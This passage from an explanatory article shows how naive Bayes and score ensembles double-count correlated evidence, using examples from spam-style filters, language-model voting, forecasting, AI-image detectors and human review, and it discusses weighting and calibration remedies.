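Zhang (2004), in *The Optimality of Naive Bayes*, objects that this doesn't explain why dependence so rarely pushes a probability across 50%. Zhang proves that the true odds equal the naive odds times a correction factor. For two pieces of evidence, the factor is

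[P(E₂ | H and E₁) / P(E₂ | H)] / [P(E₂ | not H and E₁) / P(E₂ | not H)]

The numerator is how many times as likely E₁ makes E₂ in one class, and the denominator is the same quantity in the other class. Suppose "wire" and "transfer" each appear in 10% of harmful and 2% of harmless messages, and either word makes the other five times as likely in both classes. The factor is then 5/5 = 1, so multiplying the two words' likelihood ratios (10%/2% = 5 each) correctly gives 25, even though the words are strongly dependent. With many features, factors above and below 1 can also cancel.

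For a copied flag, the factor is far from 1. The first flag raises the probability of the second from 90% to 100% among harmful messages, and from 5% to 100% among harmless ones. The factor is therefore 1.11/20, or 1/18, which exactly cancels the second count of the flag's likelihood ratio. Naive Bayes also gets the class wrong here, because its posterior of 76.6% is above one half and the correct 15.4% is below it. Even when it gets the class right, a platform that automatically deletes messages above 90% would delete a message estimated at 99% whose true probability is 51%.

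Multiplying can also be defended when the dependence is unknown. Kupervasser, in *The Mysterious Optimality of Naive Bayes*, shows that the naive product has the smallest average squared error if every possible pattern of dependence is equally likely. That assumption doesn't suit classifiers that learned from similar data, since they are much more likely to share mistakes than to avoid each other's. Without any assumption about the overlap, two flags from filters with these error rates could have any likelihood ratio from 16 upwards, so the posterior could be anything from 14% to 100%.

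### How far off the probabilities are

*Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models* (Nguyen and O'Connor, 2015) compares naive Bayes with logistic regression, which fits all the weights together and so doesn't assume independence. Both models predicted from the words of a tweet whether its author had included a smiley. They were trained on 100,000 tweets and tested on 100,000 later ones. Naive Bayes had a slightly higher F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity), at 73.8% against 72.9%, but its calibration error was also higher, at 0.105 against 0.041. Both models' scores were too low at the bottom of the scale and too high at the top, and naive Bayes's were further off. Counting the same evidence more than once would produce this pattern.

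Garcia, Noriega de la Colina and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, converted medical measurements into yes-or-no features, applied naive Bayes to three public datasets, and then corrected the scores with beta calibration. The calibration slope in the table is the number by which the log-odds of the scores should be multiplied, so 1 is ideal and lower values mean overconfidence.

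| Dataset | Slope, raw | Slope, calibrated | Brier score, raw | Brier score, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.182 | 0.172 |
| Breast cancer | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.051 | 0.043 |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.117 | 0.108 |

A slope of 0.16 turns a score of 99.9% into about 75%. The breast cancer data probably did worst because the 30 measurements overlap so much. They include the radius, perimeter and area of the same cell nuclei, so a large nucleus counts as evidence at least three times.

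A calibration map can correct for double-counted evidence only on average. Suppose two messages both have a naive likelihood ratio of 324, one from two copies of the same filter and the other from two independent filters. Their true ratios are 18 and 324, but a map that uses only the naive score must give both messages the same probability.

Ignoring dependence also wastes evidence. Lehner and Sadigh (1991), in *Reasoning under Uncertainty*, simulated random problems with one yes-or-no hypothesis and either four or seven pieces of evidence. They measured the separation between the posteriors for true and false hypotheses in standard deviations. Going from four pieces to seven raised this separation from 1.00 to 1.61 with exact calculation, but only from 0.60 to 0.68 with naive Bayes. The simulation drew every probability at random, which probably creates stronger and more erratic dependence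 than most real data have.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers often ask several language models the same question and treat agreement as extra evidence. Agreement is extra evidence only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined pairs of models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. If wrong answers were random, two models that were both wrong would pick the same option a third of the time. The models agreed substantially more often than that, and one pair of related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or architecture, and also between more accurate models, so better models may not solve the problem.

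On questions about Colombian law, overlapping errors kept a majority vote of models from beating the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right 98% of the time. Some of the shortfall may come from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user without the answers can't tell which one.

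*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found something similar in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough. If three forecasters are equally good and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging them is worth 3/(1 + 2r) independent forecasters. This is 1.2 for r = 0.77 and 2.1 for r = 0.2. Even an unlimited number of models with a correlation of 0.77 would be worth only 1.3.

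### Five scores from three image detectors

Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, built and deployed an ensemble to recognize AI-generated images, then tested it on 1,000 real photos of faces and 1,000 faces made by the generator StyleGAN. The ensemble combined five scores from three detectors, using a model that had learned its weights from a different set of images. The best single score came from a version of the detector AIDE trained on images from a similar generator. All figures in the table use a cut-off of 0.5. "Refitted" means that the combining model learned its weights from the face images, with separate images for testing.

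| | Best single score | Ensemble as deployed | Ensemble refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI images caught | 90.1% | 96.0% | 98.1% |
| Real images flagged | 0.7% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 129 | 14.5 | 49 |
| Positive predictive value at a base rate of 1% | 56.5% | 12.8% | 33% |
| AUC | 0.9961 | 0.9896 | 0.9985 |

The single detector and the deployed ensemble had the same accuracy on the 2,000 images, with 106 mistakes each, but the ensemble wrongly flagged 66 real images and the single detector only 7. Among 10,000 images of which 100 are AI-generated, the ensemble would catch 96 and raise about 650 false alarms, while the single detector would catch 90 and raise about 70.

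The single detector's figure is uncertain because it depends on 7 false positives. The true false positive rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 1.4%, which would put the positive predictive value between about 39% and 76%, still well above the ensemble's.

The extra detectors added little, partly because three of the five scores came from versions of AIDE that share one architecture. Two of these versions disagreed on only 14% of images, compared with an average of 34% across all pairs of scores. Removing both from the refitted ensemble left its AUC unchanged. Another detector, Nonescape, wrongly flagged 396 of the 1,000 real photos. A rule that flagged an image whenever any detector flagged it therefore made the same errors, and was right only 72% of the time.

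The weights were also fitted on the wrong images. Refitting them raised the AUC above that of the best single score, even after Singh and colleagues had calibrated that score on the same images. The refitted ensemble still has a lower positive predictive value in the table than the single detector because it flags more images at a cut-off of 0.5. Given its higher AUC, it might match or beat the single detector at a stricter cut-off, but we can't tell from the table.

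All five scores may also have relied on JPEG compression, a clue unrelated to AI. Every real photo in the test had one compression setting and every generated image had another. Singh and colleagues can't tell how much of the detectors' success came from this difference. On a second test of 80 screenshots, they couldn't distinguish the ensemble or any of the detectors from guessing.

Related detectors can also fail together. When Singh and colleagues submitted an image of a single pixel, all three versions of AIDE and one other detector returned no score. The remaining detector gave a 1.9% probability that the image was AI-generated, but the ensemble's output was 99.85% because the combining model had not learned how to interpret missing scores.

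### A reviewer and a model reading the same text

Double counting can also happen when a person checks a model's answer. A common method treats the model's posterior as the prior and multiplies its odds by a likelihood ratio based on the person's past error rates. Suppose a model gives a message an 80% probability of being harmful, and this is the exact posterior given the text. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time on both harmful and harmless messages agrees that it is harmful. Multiplying the model's odds of 4 by the reviewer's likelihood ratio of 9 gives odds of 36, or a probability of 97.3%. If the reviewer saw only the same text, the probability is still 80%, because the model's posterior already accounts for everything in the text. The 97.3% figure is correct if the reviewer judged only by the sender's history and that history is conditionally independent of the text given the class.

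Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, proved the general result and tested it on images. They combined a classifier with labels from people who had seen the same pictures, and varied how well calibrated the classifier was. The best-calibrated classifier never gave the best combined predictions. It did in a later test on photos of skin lesions, where a simulated human was given only the patient's age and sex and the location of the lesion.

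### Combining scores that overlap

The most direct remedy is to fit one model to all the scores together, for example by logistic regression on their log likelihood ratios:

log posterior odds = a + w₁ log LR₁ + w₂ log LR₂

If the sources are conditionally independent, the best weights are both 1. For the two partly dependent filters, a weight of 0.61 on each gives ratios of 34.0, 1.5 and 0.064, close to the true 34.2, 1.8 and 0.059. A simple model is often enough. In Singh and colleagues' test, logistic regression did as well as the more complicated method they had deployed. Fitting the weights requires labelled cases from the place of use, with every source's score for each case. The constant a also includes the base rate of those cases, which the developer may need to correct. If the sources are exact copies, any two weights that add up to 1 fit equally well, so the result may become unpredictable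 if one copy later breaks.

A developer with few labels can instead shrink all the weights by the same factor, which leaves one number to estimate. A weight of one half corrects for the flag that was counted twice, since the square root of 324 is 18. But a shared weight also discounts independent evidence. If a message has a flag, a copy of that flag and a complaint, the correct ratio is 18 × 10 = 180 and the posterior is 64.5%. Multiplying all three ratios gives 97%, and halving every weight gives 36.5%. The weight should apply only to the likelihood ratios, not the prior. Halving the log posterior odds of the doubled flag, as temperature scaling would, gives 64% instead of the correct 15.4%.

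Another option is to treat correlated sources as one. The simplest way is to keep the best source and drop the rest, which works if the sources are copies but otherwise loses information. In the example with two partly dependent filters, keeping one gives a posterior of 15.4% when both flag a message, but the true posterior is 25.7%. The developer can also join the sources into one feature and count how often each combination occurs in each class, as in the earlier table. With ten filters there are 1,024 combinations, most of them too rare to count reliably. Domingos and Pazzani report that earlier attempts to join or drop dependent features had mixed results. Most of those tests measured accuracy, though, and overlap between sources harms probabilities more than accuracy.

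Singh and colleagues suggest a simple rule for detectors that fail. The system answers only if at least two different architectures have returned a score, so three versions of AIDE count as one source. This rule would have prevented the wrong answer for the single-pixel image.

A developer can measure the dependence directly to find out whether any of this is necessary. Each class has to be measured separately, because sources that are conditionally independent, like the flag and the complaint, are still correlated across all messages. When harmful messages are rare, the harmless ones matter most and are also the easiest to find. Since each filter in the example catches 90% of harmful messages, the second must flag between 89% and 100% of the harmful ones that the first flags. Among harmless messages, the overlap could be anything from 0% to 100%. About 1,900 labelled harmless messages would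 contain some 96 false flags from the first filter, enough to estimate an overlap of 50% to within 10 percentage points. With that estimate, the posterior when both filters flag a message would be between 22% and 30%.
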